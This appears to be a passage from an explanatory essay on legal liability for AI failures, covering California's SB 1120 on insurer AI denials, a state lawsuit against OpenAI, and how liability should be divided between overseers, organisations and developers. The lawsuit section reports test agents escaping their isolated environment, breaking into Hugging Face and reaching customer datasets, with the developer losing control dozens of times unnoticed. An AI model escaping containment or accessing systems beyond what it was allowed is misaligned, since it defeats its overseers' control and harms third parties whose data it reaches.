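Some laws try to prevent the failure, rather than divide liability for it, by reserving a decision for a person. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer's AI tool may not deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. Insurers can still use AI, but the tool must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances and can't rely solely on data about groups.

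Formally, the professional has to consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. In Cigna's records, doctors took an average of 1.2 seconds to deny a claim, which is too little time to consider any of these.

It is much harder to tell whether a doctor who took two minutes has complied. The law sets deadlines for decisions but no minimum time for a review. A patient who receives a denial letter sees a doctor's name but cannot tell how the doctor used the time. State regulators can inspect the AI tools, so they are better placed to find out, but they would also have to test the doctors' reviews.

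An insurer also has a strong financial reason to prefer a doctor's signature to a real review. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims that Cigna's doctors denied in two months would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time. A law like SB 1120 will therefore produce real reviews only if breaking it costs the insurer more than employing those doctors, or if the insurer responds by denying fewer claims. Even a doctor who reviews claims conscientiously may follow wrong advice.

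### California's case against OpenAI

A pending lawsuit will test whether a developer is liable for inadequate oversight of its own experiments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents reached five customer datasets. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

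In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta blames OpenAI rather than the agents, dismissing talk of "rogue" AI and calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment they could escape from, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that they had escaped. OpenAI says it didn't learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents.

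OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. His point about other labs suggests that the problem is hard to solve, but if every lab knows about the problem, OpenAI could foresee it too.

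The two legal claims are based on ideas older than AI. One is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety practices. The other is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. The claim about misleading the public is more familiar, since a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. The nuisance claim is more ambitious because, if it succeeds, a developer could face court orders over how it supervises experiments, even when no contract or customer is involved.

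The fixed penalties may be small. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. Bonta has also asked for orders to change OpenAI's practices and for any profits from the alleged violations, which would give the company a stronger reason to act. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

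### Who can act on the cause?

Liability can compensate the victim, but it prevents the next failure only if it gives someone with the power to prevent it a reason to do so, and the overseer often lacks that power.

| What went wrong | Who can act on the cause |
|---|---|
| The system misreads a document | The developer, by repairing it, and the organisation using it, by testing it on real files |
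| Reviewers sign without reading | The organisation, which sets their time and targets |
| The law changes but the software doesn't | The agency that runs the software |
| Nobody tells the overseer that the system is off | Whoever designs and operates the alerts |
| A driver looks away while using driver assistance | The driver, and the carmaker through attention checks and honest advertising |
| Agents escape from a test | The developer |

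Making the overseer liable works when she controls the cause of the failure, as McGee did. It works badly for a handler with forty seconds per file, because she can't give herself more time and couldn't afford to compensate many customers. She can protect herself only by referring more claims to her supervisor or by agreeing with the system. Agreeing protects her because, as the mock-juror experiments suggest, an overseer looks worse if she rejected correct advice.

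Making the organisation liable puts the cost on whoever sets the forty seconds. The organisation is usually the best starting point for the customer too, because he knows who rejected his claim and has probably never heard of the supplier. But ordinary compensation can be a weak incentive. If the insurer wrongly rejects 20 claims of £900 and only one customer complains, it pays him £900 and keeps £17,100. A court would have to award him £18,000 to make the insurer pay for all 20 mistakes. This is an argument for punitive damages and civil penalties when most victims never find out or never complain. It doesn't apply well to a fatal crash, which nobody overlooks, so the $200 million award against Tesla needs a different justification, such as punishing reckless conduct. Financial penalties also deter a government department less, because taxpayers pay them.

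Developers can fix some faults that no single customer would pay to fix. For example, a model that misreads handwritten receipts might cost each of ten insurers £100,000 in compensation and repeated work, while retraining it would cost £300,000. No insurer would spend that much to save £100,000, but a developer liable for the full £1 million would retrain the model. The insurers would then have less reason to pay for careful review, because the developer would cover the cost of any errors their claims handlers missed.

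Sharing the liability seems to avoid both problems, but the way a court divides it matters. Suppose a £50,000 repair would prevent £100,000 of harm, and the supplier always pays a third of the harm. The repair would save the supplier only about £33,000, so it wouldn't make it. The insurer would save £67,000 but can't repair the model. Shares based on fault work better, because a supplier that skipped an obviously worthwhile repair can expect to pay most of the damages. But these shares are harder to predict. Tesla couldn't have known in 2019 that a jury would set its share at 33%, and a company that can't predict its share can't easily work out how much to spend on safety.

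In an office like the insurer's, it probably works best for the insurer to compensate the customer in full and then recover from the supplier whatever the supplier's faults cost. The customer doesn't have to find out which company misread his receipt, and each company bears the cost of what it controls. A contract can easily undo this by capping the supplier's liability. If the supplier of the receipt-reading model owes each of the ten insurers at most £20,000, its total liability is at most £200,000, and it has no financial reason to spend £300,000 on retraining.
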